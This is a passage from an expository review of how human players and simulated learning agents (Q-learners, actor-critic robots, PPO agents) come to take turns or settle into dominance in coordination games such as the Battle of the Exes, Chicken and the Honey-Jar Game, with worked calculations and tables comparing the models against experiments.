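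The model that worked relies on each agent's own past payoffs. An agent has one fixed response for each situation, which consists of the route it last took and the number of drivers who were on the freeway. It changes these responses in two ways:

1. When a situation recurs, the agent looks at its average payoff since the last time it was in that situation. If this is lower than its average over the last two rounds, it reverses its response. Otherwise it keeps it. The general name for this kind of rule is win-stay, lose-shift.
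2. The agent also reverses a response at random, with a probability of 0.25 × (100 − its average over the last two rounds) / 300, or zero if the average is above 100.

At the start, both agents take the freeway and stay on it, and an agent that ends up on the side road goes straight back. Both earn 0 while they share the freeway, so each has a one in twelve chance of a random change. Eventually one moves to the side road while the other has the freeway alone. To take turns, the agents then have to learn to leave the freeway after having it to themselves.

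The simulated pairs, like the human ones, mostly earned about 0 in the first 50 rounds and about 100 in the last 50. The formula for T also described their waiting times. Both people and agents usually needed several accidental exchanges before the pattern lasted. The curves that Helbing and colleagues fitted to the successful pairs imply that half of the human pairs needed no more than about seven exchanges, and half of the simulated pairs no more than about five. Nine in ten human pairs needed no more than about 20, and nine in ten simulated pairs no more than about 10. The model therefore does not reproduce some of the slowest human learners, although Helbing and colleagues had not adjusted it to match these numbers.

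Results from the same rule also support their conjecture about when players alternate. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave a higher payoff than taking turns, the agents learned to cooperate. When Helbing and colleagues raised the reward for defecting alone until taking turns gave the higher payoff, the agents alternated.

But the model can sustain alternation only in turns of one round, while three of the 24 human pairs alternated in longer turns. An agent that spends two rounds in a row on the side road averages −100, and its chance of a random change rises to one in six, so longer turns can't last. Averaging over three rounds instead of two can also make alternation break down, because an agent's average then goes up and down even when the pair alternate perfectly.

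### Choosing among plans

People can be much faster than this. In Arifovic and Ledyard's experiment with equal payoffs of 15 and 9, the pairs who alternated began after about eight rounds on average. Typically one player alternated from the start and the other soon joined in. A model of gradual discovery doesn't describe the first of these players, who can't have learned to take turns during the game.

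Arifovic and Ledyard began with a model of gradual discovery all the same, because it had matched human behaviour in other games. They call it individual evolutionary learning. Each agent carries a collection of plans, which are short sequences of moves such as "insist, yield", and updates the collection as the game goes on:

1. It scores every plan by the average payoff the plan would have earned against the partner's actual past moves.
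2. It makes small random changes to a few plans, altering a move or making the plan longer or shorter.
3. It builds a new collection by repeatedly drawing two plans from the old one and keeping a copy of the plan with the higher score.
4. When it has finished its current plan, it draws another, favouring those with high scores.

Plans that would have paid well multiply until the collection consists mostly of copies of one of them. Arifovic and Ledyard simulated 2,500 pairs of agents for 40 rounds and varied the maximum length of a plan:

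| Longest plan | One fixed outcome | Alternation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 moves | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 moves | 52% | 1% | 47% |
| 4 moves | 37% | 1% | 62% |
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Agents with one-move plans can't alternate, because a single move can't express turn-taking. Longer plans make alternation possible but hardly more common, and they make it harder for the agents to agree on anything. This happens because the scores depend on what the partner has been doing, as the table below shows for payoffs of 15 and 9.

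| Plan | Partner always insists | Partner always yields | Partner alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always insist | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Always yield | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Alternate in step with the partner's turns | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 |

An alternating plan scores best only against a partner who already alternates, so a small early difference between the agents tends to grow until one dominates the other.

The agents see only their own payoffs, so the comparison with people was not quite fair. When people also saw only their own payoffs, and the payoffs were slightly unequal, 65% of pairs settled on one outcome, 5% alternated and 30% did neither. The figures for agents with plans of up to two moves were 64%, 6% and 30%. Arifovic and Ledyard admit that a match this close was lucky.

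To explain the other results, they added agents with what they call inspiration. An inspired agent starts with a collection of only "insist, then yield" plans. It then learns like any other agent and may drop the plan if it scores badly. With equal payoffs, pairs with one inspired agent alternated 91% of the time, because the other agent soon scored better by joining in. Pairs with two inspired agents alternated only 61% of the time, because both insist, then both yield, and they keep miscoordinating until random changes to their plans put them out of step.

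Nobody can observe which people were inspired, so Arifovic and Ledyard chose the share of inspired agents that best fitted the results of each version of the experiment. The three percentages in each group below are the shares of pairs that settled on one outcome, alternated, or did neither.

| Payoffs | Inspired agents | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, partner's hidden | 0% | 64, 6, 30 | 65, 5, 30 |
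| Equal, partner's hidden | 15% | 51, 28, 21 | 52, 29, 19 |
| Equal, both shown | 25% | 40, 41, 19 | 30, 40, 30 |
| Unequal, both shown | 18% | 44, 32, 24 | 55, 40, 5 |

A small share of inspired agents is enough because one inspired agent can usually teach its partner. If a quarter of agents are inspired, more than a third of pairs contain exactly one of them.

The model matches human behavior very closely when the partner's payoffs are hidden, and clearly less well when they are shown. Each version had only about 20 human pairs, so even the worst mismatch might be due to chance. Under a rough statistical assumption, about one in ten simulated experiments would differ from the model's average by at least that much.

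Arifovic and Ledyard suspect that the model leaves out fairness and stubbornness. When payoffs are equal, a player may hold out for an equal share, so more pairs fail to agree. When payoffs are unequal, the fair division is less obvious and players may give in sooner. But Romero and Zhang found that unequal payoffs made it harder for people to settle on a lasting arrangement, though their payoffs were often far more unequal than in this experiment, where the players' favoured payoffs were 20 and 17. The difference Arifovic and Ledyard want to explain also rests on few pairs, since six never settled with equal payoffs and one never settled with unequal payoffs.

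### A learner with reflexes

Freire and colleagues modelled the Battle of the Exes as Hawkins and Goldstone had run it, with simultaneous and real-time versions. Their agents are simulated two-wheeled robots. One part of each robot learns from round to round, and another steers by reflex within the round, towards both rewards and away from the other robot.

At the start of a round, the learning part chooses to go for the better reward, go for the worse one, or leave the round to the reflexes. Choosing one reward switches off the robot's attraction to the other. In the simultaneous version the robots have no reflexes, so the third option means choosing a reward at random.

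The learning part, which remembers only the previous result (high reward, low reward or tie), uses a method called actor-critic learning. The critic is an estimate of how much reward usually follows each of the three results. The actor is a tally for each choice after each result, which determines how likely the agent is to make that choice again. After every round the agent calculates how much better or worse things went than expected:

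surprise = reward + 0.4 × estimate for the new result − estimate for the old result.

The agent adds 0.15 times the surprise to its estimate and 0.45 times the surprise to the tally for the choice it made, though a tally can't fall below zero. The probability of each choice is its tally plus 1, divided by the sum of all three tallies plus 3. All estimates and tallies start at zero, so each choice has a probability of one third. If the agent goes for the better reward and gets 4, the tally for that choice rises to 1.8, and its probability after the same result rises to 2.8/4.8, or 58%. If it collides instead, nothing changes, because it expected no reward and got none.

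The table compares 50 simulated pairs per condition with the human pairs. In each cell, the agents' score comes first.

| | Simultaneous, 2 and 1 | Simultaneous, 4 and 1 | Real time, 2 and 1 | Real time, 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.84 |
| Fairness ratio | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Surprisal | 1.18 / 0.61 | 1.16 / 0.62 | 1.17 / 0.71 | 1.09 / 0.56 |

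In real time, the agents avoided collisions as well as people did. Without reflexes, they collided in more than half of the rounds, slightly more often than if they had chosen by coin toss. People who chose simultaneously did much better, so they must have learned something across rounds that the agents did not.

With learning switched off, reflexes alone did no better, and efficiency fell to 0.46 with the larger prize and 0.51 with the smaller one. The two parts work well only together. The learner gives each robot a single target, and if both pick the better reward, the reflex can still turn one away. The reflex also gives the learner more useful experience, since rounds end with one high and one low reward instead of a tie.

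The close match in fairness is weaker evidence than it looks, because random play also produces fairly high fairness scores. Robots that used only reflexes, and so could not have learned any convention, had fairness ratios of 0.71 and 0.74.

The main failure was in surprisal, which was much higher for the agents than for people in every condition. As with people, it was lowest in the real-time game with the larger prize, where some pairs of agents began to take turns and others settled into complete dominance. Both patterns were more common and lasted longer there than in the other conditions.

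The equations help explain why the agents were so erratic. Suppose two agents playing for 4 and 1 happen to alternate perfectly from the start. Their tallies stop growing once the rewards match their predictions. By then, each agent has about an 84% chance of going for the worse reward after a win and about an 89% chance of going for the better one after a loss. At least one of them would therefore still break the pattern in about a quarter of rounds. Freire and colleagues add that people can grasp taking turns as a single idea, whereas the agents have to learn separately what to do after a win and after a loss.

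### How much the designers built in

All of these models can represent turn-taking because their designers chose a suitable form of memory. Predictions based on the last round, averages over the last two rounds and plans of two moves all fit strict alternation. Arifovic and Ledyard kept the two-move limit for their later simulations because it had matched the experiment with hidden, unequal payoffs, so the near-perfect fit to that experiment is not an independent test. For each of the other three versions, they adjusted the share of inspired agents to fit three percentages, only two of which are independent because the third follows from them. That leaves one independent percentage per version to test the model.

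Arifovic and Ledyard also put the alternating plan into the inspired agents. Their simulations show how the plan spreads from one player to another, but they have to assume that someone already has it. They acknowledge this, and suggest that people get the plan from earlier experience or from thinking the game through. The Hong Kong students often taught new partners what they had learned with old ones, which supports the first explanation. So does the behavior of some drivers in the experiment by Helbing and colleagues. When two pairs who had learned to take turns were combined into a group of four, they quickly found a way to share the freeway, which inexperienced groups rarely managed within 300 rounds.

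Agents can instead learn the plan before the game begins, as in a 2005 model by Hanaki, Sethi, Erev and Peterhansl that Arifovic and Ledyard discuss. During a long training phase, its agents learn which of 26 simple strategies to use. Only then do they play the 50 rounds that the researchers compare with human play. By then, most have learned to alternate, and they do so more often than people.

Helbing and colleagues gave their agents a target but no plan for reaching it. An agent stops making random changes only when it averages at least 100 points over two rounds. Because the pair can't earn more than 200 points a round between them, both agents can stop only if each averages exactly 100, which requires strict alternation. If one agent dominated, the other would average −100 and keep making changes until the dominance broke down. In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earned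 more, they set the target to what the agents could earn that way. The simulations show that trial and error can reach an equal division in a realistic number of rounds, but they can't explain why players would refuse to settle for less. The human players had also been told about the 100 points, so the model resembles the experiment in this respect.

The agents of Freire and colleagues had no plan or target, and their rule didn't favour taking turns over dominance. But the designers built in the reflex that prevents most collisions, and they searched for the learning rates and other settings that best fitted the human data. They also limited the agents to aiming for the better or the worse reward. An agent couldn't choose "always go to the top", so it couldn't use the signal-based convention, which people used more often when they chose simultaneously. This may partly explain why people did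 so much better than the agents in that version.

Freire and colleagues also ran simulations in which the better reward ranged from 1 to 32 and the worse one stayed at 1. As the gap grew, the agents relied on their reflexes in fewer rounds. Freire and colleagues predict that people would also form conventions faster with a larger gap, in line with Hawkins and Goldstone's idea that higher stakes encourage conventions. But in the model, larger rewards produce larger tallies, while the 1 added to each tally stays the same. A single win of 4 raises the probability of a choice from 33% to 58%, and a single win of 32 raises it to 89%. Doubling both rewards would therefore also make the agents' choices less random, without changing the conflict between them, as measured by the ratio of the two rewards. Hawkins and Goldstone raised only the better prize, so an experiment that raised both prizes in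 proportion would be needed to separate people's response to the gap from their response to the amount of money.

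## Pairs of reinforcement learners in repeated games

Two learners with no memory of the previous round can't take turns once they stop learning, and randomising doesn't solve this. Suppose A insists with probability p in every round and B insists with probability q. A gets the better outcome in a share p(1 − q) of the rounds, and B in a share q(1 − p). These shares are equal only if p = q. The agents then coordinate in a share 2p(1 − p) of the rounds, which is at most half. They coordinate in every round only if one always insists and the other always yields, so without memory or a shared signal they can't have both equal shares and full efficiency.

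Agents that remember who won the previous round can settle into either alternation or dominance, and both patterns reinforce themselves. The table shows this for the Battle of the Exes with payoffs of 4 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Each number is the total discounted reward an agent can expect, first if it keeps to the pattern, then if it makes the other move once before the pattern resumes.

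| Agent's position | Keeps to the pattern | Departs once |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant agent | 40 | 36 |
| Dominated agent | 10 | 9 |
| Alternating, own turn to insist | 25.8 | at most 23.2 |
| Alternating, own turn to yield | 24.2 | at most 23.2 |

A Q-learner with accurate estimates of these values will stay in its current pattern. The dominated agent would earn about two and a half times as much under alternation, but its estimates reflect what happens when it changes its own move while its partner keeps insisting, which loses it a round's payoff.

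### How a run of wins hardens into dominance

A few updates worked by hand show how quickly a pattern can form. In this example, both agents have a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Each remembers whether it got the better reward, got the worse one, or tied in the previous round. All table entries start at 0, the first round counts as following a tie, and an agent picks at random between moves with equal entries.

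In round 1, A happens to insist and B to yield. This raises A's entry for insisting after a tie to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and B's entry for yielding after a tie to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. In round 2, A has just won and B has just lost. Neither has experience of that situation, so both choose at random again. Suppose they make the same moves. From round 3 on, they no longer need chance to repeat these moves, because A's entry for insisting after a win and B's entry for yielding after a loss are both above 0, the value of the alternative.

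| After round | A: insist after a win | B: yield after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 3.49 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 4.59 | 1.15 |

In round 3, for example, A's target is 4 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 5.08, so its entry becomes 1.2 + 0.3 × (5.08 − 1.2) = 2.36. If the pattern continues, the entries approach 40 and 10.

If B experiments in round 6 by insisting, both agents get nothing. B's entry for insisting after a loss becomes 0.08, far below the 1.15 for yielding. A's entry for insisting after a win drops to 3.54, but its entry for yielding is still 0. The next round follows a tie, after which A has learned to insist and B to yield. A therefore wins again, and the experiment has only given B evidence against insisting.

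B would have to hold out for a long time to change A's behaviour. Each further tie lowers A's Q-value for insisting after a tie by only 3%, because the update target includes the discounted value of A's next move, which is still estimated as a win. A would keep insisting until it happened to yield while exploring. An ordinary Q-learner in B's position would have gone back to yielding long before then.

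Alternation can form in the same way, but this is less likely because the agents, like Vanderschraaf and Skyrms's learners, have to learn the right moves in two situations instead of one.

### Learners that also weigh fairness

McAvoy and colleagues tested how often learners with memory-one strategies end up in each pattern. At each step, one agent shifts one of its probabilities by up to 0.1, and a selfish learner keeps the change only if it then earns more against its partner's current strategy. The simulation ends when neither agent has accepted a change in 10,000 steps.

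The second type of learner, which McAvoy and colleagues call fairness-mediated team learning, has two goals. With probability ω, it accepts a change only if the change raises the sum of the two payoffs. Otherwise it accepts a change only if the change brings the two payoffs closer together. The probability depends on the current payoffs, π₁ and π₂:

ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²).

The parameter σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, the value McAvoy and colleagues used for the Battle of the Sexes, the learner always pursues a larger combined payoff when the two players' payoffs are equal. It does so 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

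In their version of the Battle of the Sexes, which they call the hero game, a player gets 3 for insisting while the partner yields and 2 for yielding while the partner insists. Both get 1 if both insist and 0 if both yield. The table shows how often pairs reached approximately efficient outcomes, and how often they reached approximately equal payoffs, in this game and in two versions of Chicken.

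| Game | Two selfish learners: efficient | Two selfish learners: equal | One fairness-weighing learner: efficient | One fairness-weighing learner: equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | over 99% | 32% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Chicken, alternation pays more than mutual yielding | over 99% | 22% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Chicken, mutual yielding pays more than alternation | 25% | 27% | 98% | over 99% |

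Pairs of selfish learners nearly always coordinated in the Battle of the Sexes, but about two thirds of them settled on unequal payoffs. When a fairness-weighing learner replaced one learner in the pair, the two almost always alternated. In the last version of Chicken, dominance is wasteful as well as unequal, because the pair earns a total of 4 when one wins and the other yields, but 6 when both yield. The fairness-weighing learner usually led both to yield in this game.

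A fairness-weighing learner can break a dominance convention because it accepts changes that reduce its own payoff. Suppose it always yields in the Battle of the Sexes, so that it gets 2 and its partner gets 3. If it starts insisting in one round out of ten, it gets 1.9 on average and its partner gets 2.8. A selfish learner would reject this change, but the fairness-weighing learner accepts it because the gap has narrowed from 1 to 0.9. Once it insists in more than three quarters of the rounds, a selfish partner earns more by yielding. The learner doesn't stop if the partner always yields, because the gap is then as large as it was at the start, or if both always insist and get 1 each, because it then looks for a larger sum. Alternation meets both of its goals by giving the players equal average payoffs and a larger sum.

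Weighing fairness requires more information than selfish learning, since the agent has to compare its partner's payoff with its own. McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for each game, mainly by finding the value that earned the fairness-weighing learner the most, although they report similar results with a single value of 0.25. Other researchers have built learners that anticipate how their partner's learning will respond to them. McAvoy and colleagues point out that this approach also needs substantial information about the partner.

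Equal payoffs are also a poor definition of fairness when the game offers the two players different payoffs. For a game in which one player's cooperation is worth more than the other's, McAvoy and colleagues changed the rule so that the learner compares the current payoffs with those the players would get if they swapped strategies. Pairs with one such learner reached a fair and efficient outcome in over 99% of runs.

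But fairness-weighing learners don't necessarily replace selfish ones. McAvoy and colleagues simulated populations in which learning rules spread according to their average payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes, two selfish learners who settle on dominance get 3 and 2. Each is equally likely to get either payoff, so a selfish learner averages 2.5, the same as it would get by alternating. Selection therefore doesn't favor a change. When agents had only a short time to learn, selfish learners did better because they settled on an outcome sooner. Fairness-weighing learners took over in games where selfish learners missed out on much of the joint payoff, including the version of Chicken with a higher payoff for mutual yielding.

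### Deeper planning and stubbornness

Learning agents can also differ in how far they plan ahead. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) studied two general-purpose learners in Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes. The first counts how often its partner has made each move after each combination of both players' last moves, and uses these counts to predict the partner's behaviour. It then searches up to eight rounds ahead for the moves with the highest expected reward. The second learner chooses among 16 fixed rules, each of which specifies a move for every possible outcome of the previous round. It follows one rule for a while, records how much reward it receives, and gradually favours the rules that bring the most reward.

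In Poland and Hutter's version of Chicken, an agent gets 4 for insisting alone, 1 for yielding alone and 2 when both yield, so taking turns gives each agent an average of 2.5, the most they can both get. Two identical planners couldn't start taking turns because they made the same move in every round. When Poland and Hutter let one planner look nine rounds ahead instead of eight, it took the better outcome and the other yielded. This shows that a small difference between learners can let them coordinate without leading them to take turns, but a single pairing of two programs doesn't establish that deeper planning generally leads to dominance.

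Poland and Hutter paired the planner with a fixed program that yielded only after the planner had insisted three times in a row. The planner gave in and let the program dominate. When two rounds of insisting were enough, the planner dominated instead. The slower learner explored more and learned to dominate even the more stubborn program. But against the planner, it usually lost in Chicken and always lost in the Battle of the Sexes, because it moved more or less at random at first. By the time it had learned anything, the planner was already insisting, and the slower learner could only adapt.

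Two identical planners did learn to alternate in the Battle of the Sexes, probably because the names of the options, "theatre" and "pub", mean the same thing to both players. If both planners try the same option first, they meet there. In Chicken, making the same move means that they both insist or both yield.

### The Honey-Jar Game

The largest test of turn-taking among simple reinforcement learners uses the Honey-Jar Game of Papadopoulos and colleagues, in which two to ten agents play bear cubs that start two steps from a jar of honey. At each moment, every cub sees the others' positions and either takes a step or stays where it is. The episode ends when at least one cub reaches the jar. A cub that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all of the cubs arrive together, each of them gets a smaller fixed reward, which is 100/n in the main version with n cubs. A cub gets nothing if it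 doesn't reach the jar or if all the cubs arrive at once.

The researchers trained Q-learners with two kinds of state. One included only the current positions, and the other also included which agent, if any, had won alone in the previous episode. The number of training episodes grew with the number of agents, from 1,000 for two to 385,281 for ten.

To compare the results with Perfect Alternation, they slide a window of n episodes along the record and score how close each window comes to giving every agent one lone win. Take a window with three agents, in which B arrives alone, then C arrives alone, then A and B arrive together. The main measure works as follows:

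1. Count the different agents that arrived (3) and divide by the total number of arrivals (4). Squaring the result gives 0.5625.
2. Count the agents that didn't arrive in each episode (2, 2 and 1) and divide the total by the 6 that perfect rotation would give. The result is 5/6.
3. Multiply the two numbers, which gives 0.47.

The alternation score is the average over all windows, so perfect rotation scores 1. Two other measures give more weight to lone wins. The first multiplies the number of episodes with a lone winner by the number of different agents that arrived, then divides by n², which gives 2 × 3/9 = 0.67 for this window. The second divides the number of agents with exactly one lone win by the total number of arrivals, which gives 2/4 = 0.5.

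With two agents, the main measure is 1 for a window in which each agent wins once and 0.25 for a window in which the same agent wins twice. The table shows its values for some familiar patterns.

| Pattern with two agents | Fairness ratio | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 1 | 1 |
| A B B A A B B A | 1 | 0.68 |
| A A A A A B B B B B | 1 | 0.33 |
| Signal-based convention, in the long run | 1 | 0.63 |
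| Dominance by A | 0 | 0.25 |

The score distinguishes the first three patterns, which the fairness ratio can't do. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two to illustrate this problem with the ratio. But the score measures only one kind of fairness, regular rotation. Two agents that let a fair public coin decide every round waste nothing and have equal chances, yet they score well below 1.

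### Comparing learners with random play

Alternation scores, like fairness ratios, have to be compared with random play. If two agents in the Honey-Jar Game take each step with probability ½, one of them arrives alone in 81.5% of episodes. A window of two episodes then has a 33% chance of one win each (a score of 1), a 33% chance of two wins for the same agent (0.25), and a 30% chance of one win and one tie (0.22). Two ties score 0. The average is about 0.48, close to the 0.486 that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured over 10,000 episodes. Random play has a fairness ratio of 0.97.

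The next table compares learners with random players, using figures from both papers. Reward fairness is the lowest earner's total divided by the highest earner's. The learners' figures in that column are for agents without memory.

| Agents | Reward fairness: learners | Reward fairness: random | Alternation: learners without memory | Alternation: learners with memory | Alternation: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
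| 2 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.315 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

The learners scored below random players on all three measures described above, at every group size and with either kind of state. The only exception was a squared version of one measure, on which ten agents with memory scored 5% to 7% above random. Alternation rose early in training, while the agents were still moving mostly at random, and then fell as they began to act on what they had learned.

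Reward fairness conceals this only in groups of three or more. With two agents, one ended up always winning, and reward fairness was low, at 0.49. In larger groups, agents can earn similar amounts by arriving together. A related measure scores how close a group comes to perfect rotation, based on how often and how regularly each agent wins alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues got a score similar to that of five learners from invented sequences in which three or four of the five agents stopped winning alone for the last 90% to 95% of the run. If the real learners behaved like this, much of their similar rewards probably came from arriving together.

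Scoring below random play is weaker evidence against agents without memory than it seems. Every episode starts from the same positions, so once these agents have a fixed policy and stop experimenting, every episode ends the same way. With n agents, repeating a single outcome scores at most 1/n² on the main measure, or 0.25 for two agents, 0.11 for three and 0.04 for five. These limits are all far below the scores for random play. The measured scores are slightly above the limits, as one would expect if they include the early period of experimentation.

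Only the agents with memory could have represented a rotating policy, using a rule such as "go for the jar if the agent before me won last time". Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that both kinds of agent could have done so, and that scores below random were therefore avoidable. Because this argument holds only for the agents with memory, their scores are more informative. With up to five agents, they were almost the same as the scores of agents without memory.

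Low alternation doesn't imply waste either. Two agents in a stable dominance convention collect the full reward in every episode and still score 0.25 on alternation, about half the score of random play. The efficiency figure is needed to distinguish dominance from a failure to coordinate. Over the whole training run, efficiency was 0.67 for two learners without memory and 0.82 for random players, so the learners also wasted more rewards than random players did.

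### Why the learners rarely yield

The payoffs of the Honey-Jar Game may explain much of this failure. In the Battle of the Exes, an agent that yields to an insisting partner gets 1 instead of 0. In the two-agent Honey-Jar Game, it gets 0 whether it yields or collides, so it gains nothing in the current episode by letting its partner win. With three agents, yielding is worse than joining in. If one other agent is about to reach the jar, an agent gets 33 by arriving at the same time and nothing by staying back. As with the two fishermen who can share the good spot, only later rewards can make yielding worthwhile.

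Papadopoulos and colleagues also point to this delay. An agent has to learn that letting others win now will bring it a win some episodes later, which they think independent Q-learners cannot do even with a discount factor of 0.999. The problem may be more basic, because standard Q-learning uses only the reward in the last update of an episode, when no further state follows. If these agents learned this way, a win in a later episode added nothing to the value of yielding in the current one, whatever the discount factor.

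A variation on the game supports the idea that payoffs matter. Papadopoulos and colleagues retrained the agents with a rule that splits the 100 equally among all who arrive, so two colliding agents get 50 each. An agent that yields to a partner who goes for the jar then gives up 50. The alternation score for two agents fell from 0.315 to 0.230, below the score for complete dominance. With three or more agents, the change made little difference.

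These experiments therefore give little evidence about whether two Q-learners would take turns in the Battle of the Exes. They also used a single set of learning settings. The two-agent pairs had only 1,000 episodes and were still reducing their experimentation for the first 750, which left 250 in which to observe settled behaviour. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran one check with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Three such agents had an alternation score of 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the corresponding table-based agents. But these agents saw only positions, so no fixed policy could have made them rotate, and the check can't show whether deep learning would do better with memory.

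Earlier studies with two agents had more success. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a 2018 thesis by Puig Camps in which turn-taking was a typical outcome of simulated versions of the Battle of the Exes. They also report that the agents in Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla's *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* took turns when they could react to each other during a round. These agents counted losses more heavily than gains. When they had to choose simultaneously, loss aversion made them converge faster.

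A standard formula from behavioural economics may explain why. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses it to define learners that evaluate rewards relative to a reference point. With the typical values listed in the paper, a reward that exceeds the reference point by x counts as x^0.88, and one that falls short by x counts as −2.25x^0.88. Suppose an agent in the Battle of the Exes takes the worse reward of 1 as its reference point. Winning 4 then counts as 2.63, getting 1 counts as 0, and a collision counts as −2.25. An ordinary agent should yield only if its partner insists in more than 80% of rounds, but for this agent the threshold is 68%. Because it yields sooner, the pair should spend less time colliding. But yielding sooner would, on its own, help one agent establish dominance just as much as it would help the two start taking turns.

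## Dominance and convention in groups of deep reinforcement learners

Two players who only meet each other need one arrangement, but an agent with several partners has more options. Researchers have found three in groups of deep reinforcement learners, which choose their moves with a neural network instead of a table. An agent can learn a separate habit for each partner, such as insisting on its preferred outcome with agent 3 and yielding to agent 5. It can follow a rule about roles, such as "whoever did the chore longest ago does it next", which also works with strangers. Or the whole group can settle on one outcome for everyone.

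### A pecking order among six agents

In a dominance hierarchy, or pecking order, every pair of animals has a dominant member that usually wins contested food or mates and a subordinate that usually gives way. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether learning agents would form one on their own. In each episode of their game, Chicken Coop, a program randomly divides six agents into three pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken:

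| | B: yield | B: insist |
|---|---|---|
| **A: yield** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **A: insist** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

With these payoffs, alternation is the better of the two fair solutions. Two agents that took turns would average 1.5 each, while two that always yielded would get 0. The penalty for colliding is so large that an agent should yield to any partner that insists more than 5 times in 13.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method in which a neural network sets the probability of each move. After every 512 episodes, in which each pair of agents met about 100 times, PPO raised the probability of moves that had earned more than expected and lowered that of moves that had earned less. It also limited how far one update could change an agent's behaviour. Each agent learned independently, with its own network, and could observe only an index number that identified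 its opponent.

Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness towards a partner, g, as the share of their rounds in which it insists. For agents i and j, they then define

rapport = |gᵢ − gⱼ|.

Agent i dominates agent j if their rapport, gᵢ − gⱼ, is greater than 0.55. For example, if one agent insists in 90% of their rounds and the other in 20%, their rapport is 0.7 and the first is dominant. This threshold is demanding because, for two agents with fixed habits, it means that the dominant one gets the favoured outcome at least about 12 times as often as the other.

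Rapport can detect dominance, but it can't distinguish turn-taking from a failure to coordinate. Two agents that take perfect turns have a rapport of 0 because they insist equally often, and so do two agents that collide in every round.

All 300 populations that Rachum and colleagues trained converged to a hierarchy. They produced 248 different hierarchies, and none appeared more than three times. There are 720 ways to rank six agents, and 300 random rankings would include about 245 different ones, so chance seems to have determined which agent ranked first.

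However, the relationships within a population were not independent. Of the 248 hierarchies, 231 were linear, meaning they contained no cycles such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. If a coin toss had decided each relationship separately, about 2% would have been linear. One likely reason is that each agent used the same network against all its opponents, so learning to insist against one made it more likely to insist against the others. Biologists have found a similar effect in animals, called the winner effect.

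In a linear hierarchy, an agent's average reward depends on how many of the other five it dominates:

| Partners dominated | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per round | 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2 |

If all six took turns, they would share the same total equally and average 1.5. But agents can also earn equal amounts when one agent dominates the other in every pair. In a group of three where A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, every pair has a fairness ratio of 0, yet each agent wins half of its rounds and averages 1.5.

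Rachum and colleagues tested whether the agents needed to recognise each other by replacing a share of the index numbers with random ones. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the higher their rapport. Agents that can't tell their partners apart could still settle into different roles. With these payoffs, for instance, it is an equilibrium for two of the six agents to insist against everyone and the other four to yield to everyone, but only 8 of the 15 pairs would have a dominant member. A full hierarchy requires agents in the middle to insist against some partners and yield to others, which they can't do without recognising them.

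### Why these agents could not take turns

An agent in Chicken Coop sees the same index number whenever it meets a given partner, and doesn't see who won their last round. Like the Honey-Jar agents without memory, it therefore cannot alternate once its network stops changing. Since each episode lasts one round, the agents also have no reason to value a partner's future cooperation, whatever the discount factor.

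That left dominance as the only fully efficient pattern for a pair. Randomising as in the one-shot equilibrium would have earned each agent an average of −0.77. The experiment therefore shows that agents with names and no memory can avoid most collisions by forming a hierarchy. Because these agents had no way to alternate, it did not test whether deep reinforcement learners prefer dominance to alternation. Letting each agent see the result of its last meeting with the same partner would allow a fair test.

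In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents sometimes kept a rank for a while and then moved to another. The favoured role passed from one agent to another in these populations only because the agents' networks kept changing, and no agent had a rule for when its turn was over.

### Newcomers who inherit a rank

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could outlast the agents that formed it. They took up to four agents from a trained population, put them in a new population with untrained agents and trained the newcomers. Each newcomer took the index number of the agent it replaced. Two experienced agents were enough for the four newcomers to reproduce a median of 80% of the original relationships among the agents they replaced, compared with 50% expected by chance.

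Experienced agents can easily teach a newcomer how to behave towards them. An experienced agent keeps insisting against the index numbers it used to dominate, so a newcomer with one of those numbers gets −10 whenever it also insists. It is less obvious how newcomers learn the relationships their predecessors had with each other, since the experienced agents took no part in those.

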